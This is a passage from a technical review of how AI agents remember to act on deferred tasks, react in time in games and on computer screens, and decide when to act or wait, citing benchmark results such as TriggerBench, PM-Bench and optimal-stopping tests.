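| All related news and nothing else | 99.2% | 70.3% |

(The figures are the share of final decisions that were right.)

Better delivery helped Claude much more than it helped Qwen3-235B, which kept abandoning good plans over disruptions that would end in time. Merimi and colleagues also tried a rule that discards news of any disruption that starts after the planned activity ends. In the test where they used it, the rule raised Qwen3-235B's score from 85.3% to 92.0% and left the two stronger models' scores unchanged. A similar rule could discard news of disruptions that end before the activity begins, as long as the announcement gives an end time.

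## Remembering to act at a later moment

A list of open plans helps only if the agent acts on each plan at the right moment. That takes prospective memory, which psychologists divide by type of cue. "Phone the hotel at 17:00" has a time cue, and "book the room when the approval arrives" has an event cue. An event can remind a person of the plan, as when someone passes a mailbox and remembers the letter in their bag. The passing of time gives no such reminder, so a person has to remember to check the clock.

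The difference is less clear for an agent, because it has to check the inbox for events such as the approval just as it has to check the clock.

### Recalling an instruction and acting on it

If the traveller asks, "What were you going to do once my leave was approved?", the model can use the question as a cue to look for the earlier instruction. The approval email doesn't mention a hotel, so the model has to connect it with Wednesday's instruction unprompted, while dealing with the rest of the inbox.

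*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in June 2026 with 440 of its 488 invented scenarios, leaving out those about software code. In each, the user mentions something early in a conversation, and a later remark makes it matter again. For example, the user says that their cello is in the trunk of the taxi, talks about other things, and then says that the taxi has arrived. The model should remind them to take the cello.

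GPT-4o received two versions of the same conversations. One version ended with a direct question, such as where the cello was, and GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even when the conversation was 100,000 tokens long. Without the question, it gave the reminder in over 90% of the shortest conversations but in fewer than 40% of the longest. The reminder rate for Qwen3-235B, a reasoning model, fell from 96% to 44%.

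Reminders about rules were an exception. If a user had resolved not to spend more than $50 on a takeout order and later asked for an $85 sushi platter, GPT-4o still objected about 90% of the time at 100,000 tokens. The request shares words with the rule, which helps the model find the rule much as a question would.

The users in these scenarios never asked for a reminder. When Zhang and colleagues added a request for one, GPT-4.1's success rate in scenarios like the cello rose from 57% to 100%. For time commitments it rose only from 59% to 81%, the lowest rate among the four kinds tested in ordinary conversations with an explicit request. In conversations of 40,000 tokens, the rate for time commitments with a request was 58%.

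A model can also fail to follow an earlier instruction within a single reply. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) gave three models a writing task with a formatting rule, then added another task, such as a math problem. The models mostly still followed rules that apply to every word, such as avoiding commas. Compliance fell most for rules that apply at the end, and DeepSeek-V3.1's compliance with instructions for ending the reply dropped by 50 percentage points. Putting the rule in a heading and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt raised compliance to 90–100%.

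That improvement is probably exaggerated, because the version with the reminder also left out the original writing task. Some failures may not be due to forgetting. For example, a model that ended its essay with the required phrase and then solved the math problem would fail the check because the phrase no longer came last.

### Needed and unneeded reminders

TriggerBench also tests whether a model stays silent when a reminder would be pointless, for example because the user says the driver has just reminded them about the cello. In a third version, a reminder is needed, but the user's last message also asks for something unrelated, such as a Thai restaurant.

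| Model | Reminded when needed | Reminded when needed, with a second request | Silent when no reminder was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 98% | 92% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 90% | 65% | 43% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 93% | 64% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 37% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 22% | 83% |

GPT-5.2 at high effort almost never missed a reminder, but it also gave one in 56% of the cases that needed none. Reasoning helped it most when there was a second request to answer, and made almost no difference to how often it gave unneeded reminders. GPT-4o gave far fewer unneeded reminders, but when there was a second request, it usually answered that request and left out the reminder.

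The benchmark's overall score doesn't show this trade-off. Models should give a reminder in 976 of the 1,265 cases, so a model that always gave one would score 77%, not far below the 83% that GPT-5.2 scores at high effort. The average of the first and last columns is 71% for GPT-5.2 at high effort and 73% for GPT-4o, but this comparison is rough because the cases where a model should stay silent cover only three of the five kinds of scenario.

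The instructions may have encouraged the extra reminders, because in all but the coding scenarios they told the models that a heads-up is better than letting the user forget. On a sample of 260 cases, Zhang and colleagues instead warned GPT-5.2 that false alarms would be heavily penalized. It then stayed silent in 55% of the cases that needed no reminder, up from 42%, but its success with competing requests fell from 92% to 57%. When told to be "hyper-vigilant", GPT-4o gave more reminders, both needed and unneeded. The prompts seem to have mainly changed how readily the models spoke up, a bias that researchers can measure separately from the ability to tell which cases need a reminder.

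TriggerBench doesn't test for false alarms on time commitments. In one scenario, a user says at 13:30 that some cell samples must go into the centrifuge in 45 minutes, and at 14:08 announces a late lunch. The model should mention the samples. Zhang and colleagues left out cases where no reminder is needed because the user would have to say something like "I'll wait until 14:15 before going to lunch", which would reveal the calculation being tested. As a result, a model that mentioned the deadline after every message would get a perfect score. A two-minute coffee break at 13:35 might have worked as a control, since the user wouldn't need to mention the deadline and the samples wouldn't be due for another forty minutes.

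### A simulated week

PM-Bench, from July 2026, counts false alarms for both kinds of cue. Liu and Gabriel adapted it from Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to test prospective memory. The agent plays through seven simulated days, divided into 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities to move the day along, and may choose up to eight actions from a menu. The week has 81 scored tasks. About two-thirds have event cues and the rest have time cues. The menus also contain 74 decoys.

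In one step, the agent is making breakfast, and its options include taking an antibiotic at breakfast, finishing an intake form, and cleaning a mug. Only the antibiotic is due. The form is a real task, but it isn't due until an appointment website posts it.

The agent has to check that website itself. The website is one of 11 channels, including the clock and an email inbox, that the agent sees only when it asks. Even "send the library email at 11:50" therefore requires the agent to think of checking the time. Some tasks change during the week, and seven come up on one day and are due on a later one.

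The menu makes the test easier than real life in one way, because it shows the agent the text of each task at every step. A traveller's assistant would have to remember to book the hotel without that reminder.

The main score, Set-F1, uses F1 to compare the set of actions the agent chose with the set that was due. It is twice the number of correct actions, divided by the sum of that figure, the false actions and the misses. Suppose an agent should send a budget note, respond to a moved call and check in with a manager, all at the same step. If it does only the first two, it has two correct actions, no false ones and one miss, so it scores 4 / (4 + 0 + 1), or 80%.

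If the agent instead sends the budget note and does something irrelevant, it has one correct action, one false action and two misses, so it scores 2 / (2 + 1 + 2), or 40%. The benchmark calculates the final score by adding up each of the three counts over all 80 steps and then applying the formula. A step where nothing is due and the agent does nothing doesn't affect the score.

### To-do lists and periodic reminders

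Liu and Gabriel ran eight models through the week, once for each setup. The plain agent had only the conversation to rely on. Another kept a to-do list, which it rewrote at every step. Others received periodic reminders to consider checking the channels, either every 30 or 60 simulated minutes or only if the agent switched them on. The reminders could name channels worth checking but didn't include their contents.

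| Setup | Average Set-F1 | Tasks that require checking the clock | Tasks that require checking another channel | Tasks carried across days | False actions, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 60.0% | 46% | 3% | 45% | 199 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 45% | 2% | 38% | 134 |
| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 55% | 10% | 50% | 178 |
| Reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 55% | 11% | 32% | 422 |
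| Reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 60% | 16% | 36% | 489 |

(The middle three columns show the share of tasks done on time. The figures for other channels combine the published results for each channel.)

The plain agents rarely checked anything but the clock, and caught only 4 of 120 cues in the other channels. In one run, a notice about a library hold made a task due, but GPT-5.4 never looked at that channel and did nothing.

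With reminders every 30 minutes, the eight models together caught 15 more of these cues than the plain agents and 27 more of the cues that required checking the clock, but they also took 290 more false actions. The reminders contained no instruction to act, but the models may have taken them as a sign that something was due. Checking more often was not enough by itself. A setup in which three helper agents suggested what to check made 1,661 queries, compared with 106 for the plain agents, but caught only 5% of the cues outside the clock.

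The to-do list produced the fewest false actions, but it did worse than no list on tasks carried across days. Its design may explain the weaker result. The list could hold only five items, and the agent was told to keep the most urgent, which favors tasks due today over those due later in the week. The agent was also told to identify each task by its number on the current menu, and these numbers changed every day. An entry from Monday could therefore refer to a different action on Tuesday, unless the agent had added a note.

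No setup completed more than half of the tasks carried over from one day to another. In one failure, GPT-5.4 carried out the actions that the scene called for but missed one from an earlier day that was due at the same step.

### What the 65.1% stands for

According to the tables in PM-Bench, the highest score in the study was 79.1%, by GPT-5.4 with optional reminders. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% as a plain agent. The abstract gives the best result as 65.1%, by a GPT-5.4 agent, but in the tables that figure is the average of all eight models with optional reminders.

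The average also depends heavily on one small model. Qwen3-8B scored 42.0% as a plain agent and 71.9% with optional reminders, while none of the other seven models gained more than seven points. Without Qwen3-8B, the to-do list has the highest average at 65.0%, followed by optional reminders at 64.1% and the plain agent at 62.6%. The ranking of these three is uncertain because each combination of model and setup ran only once. The evidence that automatic reminders lower the average is more convincing, because the drop appears at both intervals.

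### Storing intentions separately

Many memory systems for agents save notes and retrieve those that resemble the current situation. This works poorly for prospective memory, because a note can be relevant long before its task is due. In *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, Zhao and Wu (2026) tested six such systems on PM-Bench with DeepSeek-Chat. All six scored between 46.5% and 58.3%, below the 67.7% DeepSeek-Chat scored without a memory system.

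One proposed design keeps a record of each intention, with a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or canceled). The language model fills in the records and judges whether an event has happened. Ordinary code compares trigger times with the clock and marks finished tasks as done. A record can also name the channel where its trigger will appear, so the agent can check that channel without needing a general reminder to look around.

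With this store, DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9% and missed none of the seven tasks carried across days; it had previously missed four. Seven tasks is a small sample, but the to-do list had failed on this kind of task. False actions rose slightly, from about five in the week to seven.

Zhao and Wu take 65.1% as the best earlier result and conclude that small models with their store can beat large ones. Two of their small models did score higher, at 66.2% and 70.1%, but both are well behind GPT-5.4's actual 79.1%, and DeepSeek-Chat leads GPT-5.4 by less than four points. Gemma-E2B, which is small enough to run on a phone, still improved remarkably, from 4.2% without the store to 66.2% with it.

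In November 2026, Bei and colleagues published a more flexible version, Pro-Memory. It stores the goal and any condition for acting, with links to the messages they came from, but leaves the exact action open until the time comes. At each step, the model reviews the pending goals that might be affected and decides whether to act, check something first, or wait. A second check can then hold back an action that the evidence doesn't support. Once the agent acts on a one-time goal, the system removes it.

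| Average of five models on PM-Bench | No memory system | Pro-Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Set-F1 | 47.9% | 73.2% |
| Missed tasks | 55% | 33% |
| False actions per simulated week | 25 | 6 |

Pro-Memory reduced both misses and false actions, which neither the automatic reminders in PM-Bench nor the changed prompts in TriggerBench did. In one example, the agent was supposed to call an insurance desk at a set time, but the user later canceled the call. Two other memory systems proposed the call too early, and one of them proposed it again after the cancellation. Pro-Memory made neither mistake, but it still missed a third of the tasks overall.

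Keeping the list of intentions from one step to the next accounts for little of the gain. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its pending intentions at every new event, the scores of two Claude models fell by only about two points, possibly because the acting model could still read the earlier conversation. Removing the links to the original messages lowered the score of one of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, by 8.5 points. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the model check what the user said about each goal and whether its condition now holds, though no experiment removed that check alone.

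In the main results for the two Claude models, Pro-Memory had an extra component that learned from the test's own scoring after each simulated day. The rival systems didn't get this help. In repeated runs with three models, Pro-Memory beat the best rival by an average of 3.9 points with the component and 1.9 points without it.

That rival was usually the method from *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which averaged 69.5% in the main test. A second model watches the agent work and decides whether to remind it of something. Wu and colleagues designed the method for long tasks, in which agents forget requirements they read earlier. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on command-line tasks from 37.6% to 45.9%. Being selective made little difference on customer-service tasks, where a version that gave a reminder at every step succeeded 61.5% of the time, compared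 with 61.2% for the selective one. An unneeded reminder wastes some tokens, which is less serious than an unneeded booking that can cost the traveller €420.

### Intentions that nobody stated

Every intention store needs a source of intentions. According to *ProMemAgent* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026), recent commercial agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots follow up on goals over time but still depend largely on users to state them. ProMemAgent tries to infer goals from what a wearable camera and microphone pick up. If the user runs out of oat milk at breakfast, the agent notes situations in which this might matter later, such as when the user passes a grocery store.

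Guessing at unstated intentions makes false alarms more likely, and the accompanying benchmark tests for them more thoroughly than TriggerBench does. Each of its 250 scenarios comes in four versions, and the user needs the reminder in only one. In the other three, the user doesn't pass a store, has already bought the milk, or never ran out. An agent that always gave the reminder would be right only a quarter of the time, for an F1 of 40%. Xu and colleagues report that ProMemAgent beat the best of 19 other systems by 9.7 points of F1.

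## Acting while the world keeps moving

An agent that remembers a task at the right moment can still act too late, because the world changes while it decides. In a game of Snake from *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly identified a left turn as safe and chose it. The model took 824 milliseconds to answer, but the snake moves every 667 milliseconds. By the time the turn took effect, the snake had moved down, and turning left from there killed it.

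Pan and colleagues call the time from an observation to the moment the resulting action takes effect the action age. It can be longer than the response time, because a finished answer may have to wait for the next move in the game. The age has four parts:

action age = reading + reasoning + writing + execution.

Reading is the time the model takes to process its input, and it is usually short. Reasoning is the time it spends producing text for its own use, writing is the time it spends producing the action, and execution covers everything after that. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a model that supervises other agents read its input in about 0.2 seconds and could give a one-token decision within 0.3 seconds. When it reasoned first, it wrote about 1,800 tokens and took 30 seconds.

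Suppose a prompt to press a certain key appears for 600 milliseconds. A model needs 150 milliseconds to read the screen, 500 to reason, 200 to write the command and 50 to execute it. It presses the right key after 900 milliseconds, 300 too late.

| Change to the model | Action age | In time? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 ms | No |
| Reads twice as fast | 825 ms | No |
| Reasons and writes twice as fast | 550 ms | Yes |
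| Doesn't reason | 400 ms | Yes |

These figures assume that the model looks at the screen the moment the prompt appears, but most agents look only after finishing their previous decision. If every decision takes 550 milliseconds, the agent has to look within the first 50 milliseconds of the prompt, which happens about 9% of the time. If decisions take 400 milliseconds, it succeeds half the time. To catch every prompt, it has to decide in 300 milliseconds or less.

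### The same games, paused and running

Pan and colleagues gave models text descriptions of six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. They ran the same tasks with the game paused during each response, at normal speed, and faster. When the game wasn't paused, it continued with the model's previous command while the model decided on the next one. They mainly compared GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about 19 seconds per response at medium reasoning effort, with Jev, which took about half a second. Jev is a decision model that rates a fixed set of choices instead of writing an answer.

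| Game clock | GPT-6.1 Sol | Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Paused during each response | 43.9 | 28.3 |
| Normal speed | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 1.5 times normal speed | 1.5 | 10.9 |
| Twice normal speed | 1.5 | 6.6 |

(The scores are averages over the six games, where 100 means reaching a set target. Those for paused and faster games are calculated from the published results for each game.)

GPT-6.1 Sol did better in five of the six games when they were paused, but made almost no progress when they ran. Its median response in Snake took 14 seconds, enough time for the snake to move 21 times. Jev scored about half as much at normal speed as it did when the games were paused, and about a quarter as much at double speed. The exception was a game about flying a bird between pipes, where Jev did about equally badly either way. Each answer in that game is a complete schedule of wing flaps that keeps running while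 the model works on the next one, which Pan and colleagues suggest makes delays less harmful.

To score well, a model needs to give good answers as well as fast ones. Open-Jev-2B responded faster than Jev but scored 1.7, hardly more than GPT-6.1 Sol. StartLux 27B had the best score at normal speed, 16.6, although it was slower than eight of the other nine decision models.

The study didn't test GPT-6.1 Sol with less reasoning, so a strong general model may be able to do better than the results suggest. The nearest comparison is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning off, which still took 7.7 seconds on average and scored 2.4.

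### Teaching the fast model between games

Pan and colleagues then used GPT-6.1 Sol to write instructions for Jev. Between games, GPT-6.1 Sol studied Jev's failures and tried other moves from saved positions in paused or slowed games. It turned what worked into short rules, such as releasing Mario's jump button before jumping again. Jev tried the draft rules at its real speed, and GPT-6.1 Sol revised them. The system adopted new rules for a game only if they raised Jev's score on separate tasks, and Jev then played without help.

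Jev's score rose from 13.5 to 24.2 after two rounds, with gains in all six games. That is about a third of the way to GPT-6.1 Sol's score in paused games. Practice seems to have been essential. One round with both kinds of practice raised the score to 19.4, while rules written only from recordings of failures left it at 13.1. With only one kind of practice, the score was 14.1 or lower, although the amount of practice differed between these tests.

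The same rules raised StartLux 4B from 12.2 to 25.1, but most of that gain came from a single obstacle game, where its score rose from 2.0 to 64.5. StartLux 27B improved by 3.8 points overall and got worse in two games. Nobody tested the rules on a new game. The method also needs a world that the teacher can save and replay, so models can't use it to practise on real hotel bookings.

### Correct but late on a computer screen

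Dong, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?*, built a test much like the 600-millisecond example. A prompt appears briefly on a screen, and the agent must press the key it shows, which is F12, Enter or Esc. Working in the usual way, the main model, Holo-3.1-35B-A3B, which is designed to operate computers, needed 411 milliseconds and 48 tokens per decision. At 181 tokens a second, writing those tokens took about 265 milliseconds, nearly two-thirds of the time. The agent usually had to make two decisions, one to wait and one to press the key, so its median reaction time was 567 milliseconds.

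The solution was to have the model do most of its writing in advance. While the screen wasn't changing, the model wrote a decision tree, here a list of cases, each with a sign to look for, an action and a deadline. When the screen changed, the same model only had to name the matching case, and a program pressed the key. Each decision took 273 milliseconds and 30 tokens.

| How long the prompt stays | Usual method | Prepared tree |
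|---|---|---|
| 500 ms | 0% | 67% |
| 600 ms | 10% | 69% |
| 650 ms | 29% | 71% |
| 700 ms | 88% | 95% |
| 750 ms | 93% | 98% |

(The figures are the share of 42 trials in which the right key arrived in time.)

In a repeat with new trials at 650 milliseconds, the tree succeeded 79% of the time and the usual method 50%. Neither method worked at 250 milliseconds, and at 700 milliseconds and above the difference between them could be due to chance. So the tree helped this model only when the window was roughly half a second. It would help a slower model over a different range of windows, provided that model could still pick a case quickly.

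Preparing the tree also takes about 2.4 seconds of quiet screen for this model. When the prompt came after half a second or one second, the tree wasn't ready and every trial failed. With four seconds, all 42 trials succeeded.

The number of cases the tree can hold also affects how often the agent presses a wrong key. When the prompt could ask for any of five keys and the tree could hold only one case, the model wrote vague signs such as "Prompt visible", and the agent pressed a wrong key in 13 of 42 trials. With room for seven cases, the model added catch-all cases that pressed a default key, which led to 15 wrong presses. With room for exactly five, the agent pressed no wrong keys. A developer who doesn't know how many outcomes are possible could therefore end up with an agent that acts wrongly instead of late.

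Only two of the six models that Dong and colleagues tested did better with trees. On 39 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, an outside set of web pages that change by themselves, the tree agent completed six and the usual agent completed seven. The four tasks that only the tree agent completed all involved dashboards and a response it could prepare in advance. The five that only the usual agent completed needed several steps, or details that appeared too late to include in a tree.

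Very short windows also seem to be rare. Dong and colleagues collected 19 documented response times from real systems, and only five were under a second. Three of those were for double taps, double clicks and long presses, which an agent's software can perform with a single command. The other two were for a start-up key on fast-booting computers and a defensive move in a fighting game. Pop-up notifications last two to ten seconds, and login codes usually change every 30 seconds. Holo can respond to both in time without a tree, but a model that reasons for 19 seconds would miss the notifications.

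### Acting before the screen has settled

An agent can also look too early. If it takes a screenshot immediately after clicking a link, it will base its next decision on a half-loaded page, so developers usually add a fixed pause after every action. In the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this pause ranges from zero to ten seconds, according to *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026).

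No fixed pause suits every action. In the OSWorld runs of Su, Shao and colleagues, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle, but the slowest 1% of steps took 15.8 seconds or more. A pause of the median length would be too short half the time, while one of 15.8 seconds would nearly always be long enough but would waste almost 14 seconds on an average step.

With the standard pauses, an agent running on MiMo-V2.6-Flash acted on a screenshot of a still-changing screen in 9.6% of its steps. In 17.4% of steps, some part of the screen changed significantly between the screenshot and the action, but the area around the agent's target had changed in only 1.2% of the actions aimed at a particular spot.

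Su, Shao and colleagues added NightWatch, a model with 0.8 billion parameters that monitors the screen and answers simple questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared. Depending on the answers, the harness interrupts the main model's reasoning, cancels an outdated action, or ends the pause. In a color-matching game, the main model chose a cyan square, but the squares moved during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. The harness canceled the click, which would have hit an orange square.

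Deciding when to end the pause is hard because a page can stop changing for a moment and then continue loading. Su, Shao and colleagues therefore trained the watcher on recordings in which each moment was labeled by whether the screen stayed the same for the next second. In a single run of the 100 OSWorld tasks, the time outside the main model's calls was 113 seconds per task with the watcher and 180 with a simpler rule that waited for the pixels to stop changing.

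| MiMo-V2.6-Flash on OSWorld | Fixed pauses | NightWatch |
|---|---|---|
| Steps based on a still-changing screen | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Steps in which the screen changed before the action | 17.4% | 8.3% |
| Time per task outside model calls | 197 s | 133 s |
| Total time per task | 666 s | 615 s |
| Tasks completed | 66.3% | 68.0% |

The watcher clearly saved time, but it may not have helped the agent complete more tasks. On 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, which is within the variation between runs, and it didn't change with a smaller main model. The agent failed 21 of the 49 tasks every time, with or without the watcher. In those 21, it took an average of 9.1 seconds to generate each step, and the screen often changed faster than that. Interrupting the model gives it a newer screenshot, but it still takes as long to decide.

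### Running a fast and a slow model together

GPT-6.1 Sol taught Jev between games, but a slow model can also work while a fast one plays. Wen, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), using three games that advance after a fixed number of tokens. DeepSeek V3 made a quick decision at every step, and DeepSeek R1 reasoned over several steps to produce a plan. AgileThinker combines the two by running both models at once, and the fast one reads the slow one's unfinished reasoning before it moves.

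The fast model alone scored 0.89 out of 1 in easy games but 0.15 in hard ones. The slow model alone fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. AgileThinker fell only to 0.50 in hard games and to 0.58 at 4,000 tokens per step. Cutting off R1's reasoning at the limit did worse than using the fast model, because the cut usually came before R1 had chosen a move.

These games are slow by ordinary standards. When Wen and colleagues repeated the test with a real clock, the game advanced once every six minutes, because DeepSeek's service took 0.047 seconds per token. Other designs are much faster. In *The Latent Bridge* (2026), the fast model acts every 33 to 38 milliseconds and receives hints from a slow model, which takes about 1.5 seconds to produce each one.

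*Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator in which an agent rescues valuable objects from fire, flood or wind. The simulator normally pauses while the agent thinks, but in this study it advances 30 frames for every second of thinking, so a four-second decision uses up 120 of the 1,500 frames in a fire. The current version of the paper includes models from 2026.

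| Agent | Delay per decision | Actions taken | Value saved, thinking time free | Value saved, thinking time counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.0 s | 26 | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5 s | 11 | 37% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 s | 9 | 48% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 6 | 39% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.8 s | 5 | 46% | 11% |
| Plan in advance, with background checks | 0.4 s | 25 | not tested | 44% |

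(The figures with free thinking time are averages of the published results for the three hazards.)

GPT-3.5, by far the oldest of these language models, saved the most when thinking time counted. In the combined design, a model lists the objects to rescue in order, and the agent works through the list, consulting the model again only if the scene changes a lot. Another model checks in the background whether the current action still makes sense.

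Part of the gain from 25% to 44% came from training. The combined design used versions of GPT-3.5 trained on 1,000 examples by GPT-5, and similar training raised plain GPT-3.5 to 35%. The simulator also made the other agents stand still while they thought, whereas a person would probably keep walking.

### When more reasoning is worth the delay

If the world waits, extra reasoning costs only money and the user's patience. If it doesn't, the improvement in the decision has to outweigh the chance that the decision comes too late. Let q(t) be the probability of a right decision after t seconds of thinking, and suppose that the situation changes at a constant rate, on average after τ seconds. The probability of acting correctly in time is then

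q(t) × e^(−t/τ).

Suppose a model would be right 60% of the time if it answered at once and 80% of the time if it thought for five seconds. If the situation lasts 60 seconds on average, thinking raises the chance of success to 74%. If it lasts 10 seconds on average, thinking lowers it to 49%. The two choices are equally good when the average is about 17 seconds.

This explains why two models can swap ranks even though neither has changed. It also suggests that the right amount of reasoning under pressure is often small but not zero, and the training experiments in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* support this. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on two games that paused while it reasoned lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. The same model lost 18% on familiar tasks when it was trained on games that kept running, with new observations arriving while it reasoned. At every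 speed tested, this second version did at least as well as one trained to act without reasoning.

An agent can also limit long reasoning to the decisions that need it. *System Switch* (2026) describes earlier work in which a small model handed the decisions it was least sure of, about 15% of the total, to a large one. Together they matched the large model working alone on two benchmarks, although in both the environment doesn't change while the agent is deciding.

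Reasoning causes the least delay when it is done before anything urgent happens. The bird's flap schedules, the decision trees, the rules for Jev and the rescue lists all depend on reasoning in advance. They work less well when an event is hard to foresee, which is also when a quick reaction is most likely to be wrong.

### What faster hardware would change

Pausing a game while a model answers shows roughly how well it could play if its answers were instant. With fast enough hardware, GPT-6.1 Sol's score could rise from 1.5 to about 44, while Jev's could roughly double, to about 28. But to answer within one move of Snake, GPT-6.1 Sol would need to be 21 times faster in a typical case, and 52 times faster to do so 95% of the time.

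Companies already sell faster versions of language models, but the results so far are limited. MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed had a median response time under a second in all six games but scored only 6.0. In Mario, one response in twenty took over 13 seconds. An agent with a deadline has to plan for slow responses as well as typical ones. Developers may also use faster hardware to let models reason for longer, which would leave the action age roughly unchanged.

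An agent with a faster model would still have to wait for web pages to load. In the OSWorld runs with fixed pauses, an average task took 666 seconds, including 469 seconds of model calls. If those calls were ten times faster, the task would still take 244 seconds, and the agent would spend four-fifths of that time waiting for the screen or carrying out actions.

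## Choosing between acting now and waiting

A faster agent can meet more deadlines, but it still has to decide when to act. In most of the tasks so far, an email, a clock time or a link's lifetime fixed the right moment in advance. Often, though, nobody can know that moment beforehand. Someone who has received one offer for a bicycle, for example, has to weigh the chance of a better offer against the risk of ending up with nothing. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem.

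### The value of waiting

The rule is to act when the payoff now is at least the expected value of continuing. To find the value of continuing, start at the last possible moment and work backwards. Let g_t be the payoff from acting on day t, c the cost of waiting a day, and V_t the value of being in the situation on day t and choosing well from then on. On the last day, T, there is nothing left to wait for, so V_T = g_T. On any earlier day,

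V_t = max(g_t, E[V_{t+1}] − c),

where E is the average over everything that might happen by the next day.

Suppose the seller's offer is worth 60 and stays open until the end of tomorrow. Waiting costs 5 and brings a better offer, worth 100, with probability 0.2. If no better offer comes, the seller can still take the 60. Waiting is therefore worth

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 − 5 = 63,

and the seller should wait. With an extra day before the offer lapses, and the same chance of a better one each day, waiting would be worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 63 − 5, or 65.4.

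The seller should accept immediately only if the current offer is worth 75 or more. At 75, waiting another day gives a 20% chance of gaining 25, so the expected gain is 5, which equals the cost of waiting. This threshold doesn't depend on how many days remain. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) derives a similar result for models that can keep revising an answer, with a fixed penalty for each round. Under its assumptions, the best policy is to stop once the model's state, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold that is the same in every round.

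All of this assumes that the seller reliably takes the 60 tomorrow if nothing better turns up. Suppose an agent does the selling, and misses that last moment with probability m. Waiting is then worth

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (1 − m) × 60 − 5 = 63 − 48m.

Waiting is worth less than 60 when m is above 6.25%, so an agent that misses one such deadline in ten should take the offer today. If the agent could miss the better offer too, the limit on m would be 4.4%. Even with Pro-Memory, the intention store described earlier, agents missed a third of their tasks in a simulated week. At that rate, waiting would be worth 47.

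The right choice can therefore differ between an agent and a punctual person with the same information. A harness that wakes the agent an hour before the offer lapses lowers m and can make waiting worthwhile again. Extra time also helps, because if the offer stays open for two more days, an agent with m = 10% can wait one day and accept on the next, keeping the last day in reserve.

### Few direct tests

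Researchers have studied how people solve stopping problems for decades, but have rarely tested language models on them. The best-known example is the secretary problem, in which an employer sees candidates one at a time, must accept or reject each on the spot, and succeeds only by choosing the best one. If the employer can only rank the candidates seen so far, the best strategy for a long list is to reject about the first 37% (1/e) and then take the next candidate who is better than all of them. This strategy selects the best candidate about 37% of the time.

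An employer who knows how quality varies among candidates can do better by applying the backward recursion. In *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem*, Goldstein, Suri and colleagues (2017) calculated how good the best candidate so far has to be before the employer should hire them.

| Candidates left, including this one | Accept if better than this share of all candidates |
|---|---|
| 15 | 94.5% |
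| 7 | 87.8% |
| 3 | 69.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0% |

They had 6,537 people play a version with boxes of money. The players knew nothing about the amounts at first, but after a few games their choices came close to these thresholds. With seven boxes, a player who knows the distribution of amounts and plays optimally wins 62.2% of the time.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is the secretary game in *LatentGym*, a set of seven games that tests whether models learn from a series of related tasks. Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) gave models ten secretary games in a row that shared a hidden pattern, such as a quality threshold or a rule about the winner's position. They then trained Qwen3-8B on such games.

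| Qwen3-8B | Reward over ten games, patterns from training | Reward over ten games, new pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.58 | 4.33 |
| Trained on single games | 7.07 | 4.43 |
| Trained on series of ten games | 7.60 | 4.31 |

The improvement disappeared when the pattern changed, so the model seems to have learned particular patterns rather than when to stop. Training on three other kinds of game barely helped either, raising the score from 4.76 to 4.84. The study also tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some cases, describing the pattern made performance worse because the model accepted a candidate too early.

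The most direct test is older and much smaller. In 2024, Zhang and Zhao, in *The Art of Knowing When to Stop*, gave three models a ten-step game about alien crystals. At each step, a player either collects the value of the best crystal or tries to fuse two crystals into a better one, which earns nothing at that step. If a fusion succeeds with probability p and multiplies the value by w, it is worth trying as long as the number of steps left, including the current one, is at least

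1 / (p(w − 1)) + 1.

With p = 0.8 and w = 1.5, this gives 3.5, so the player should fuse seven times and collect for the last three steps.

| Chance of success | Value multiplied by | Best number of fusion steps | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 1.5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 20% | 3 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

(The last two columns show each model's most common switching point.)

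GPT-4 switched around the middle of the game regardless of the odds, which was too early in three versions and much too late in the fourth. Many people also switched too early or too late, but 32% switched at exactly the right step in the first version and 18% did in the last. GPT-3.5 often went back and forth between fusing and collecting.

Giving the models the formula and an example of perfect play helped more when they also had to explain why the example was right. With explanations, the best model in each version collected or fused at about the right times. In later rounds, however, the models drifted away from the optimum, while people moved towards it. The example may also have given away much of the answer. The published percentages for GPT-3.5 are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests a single run of seven rounds per version. All three models are now long out of date.

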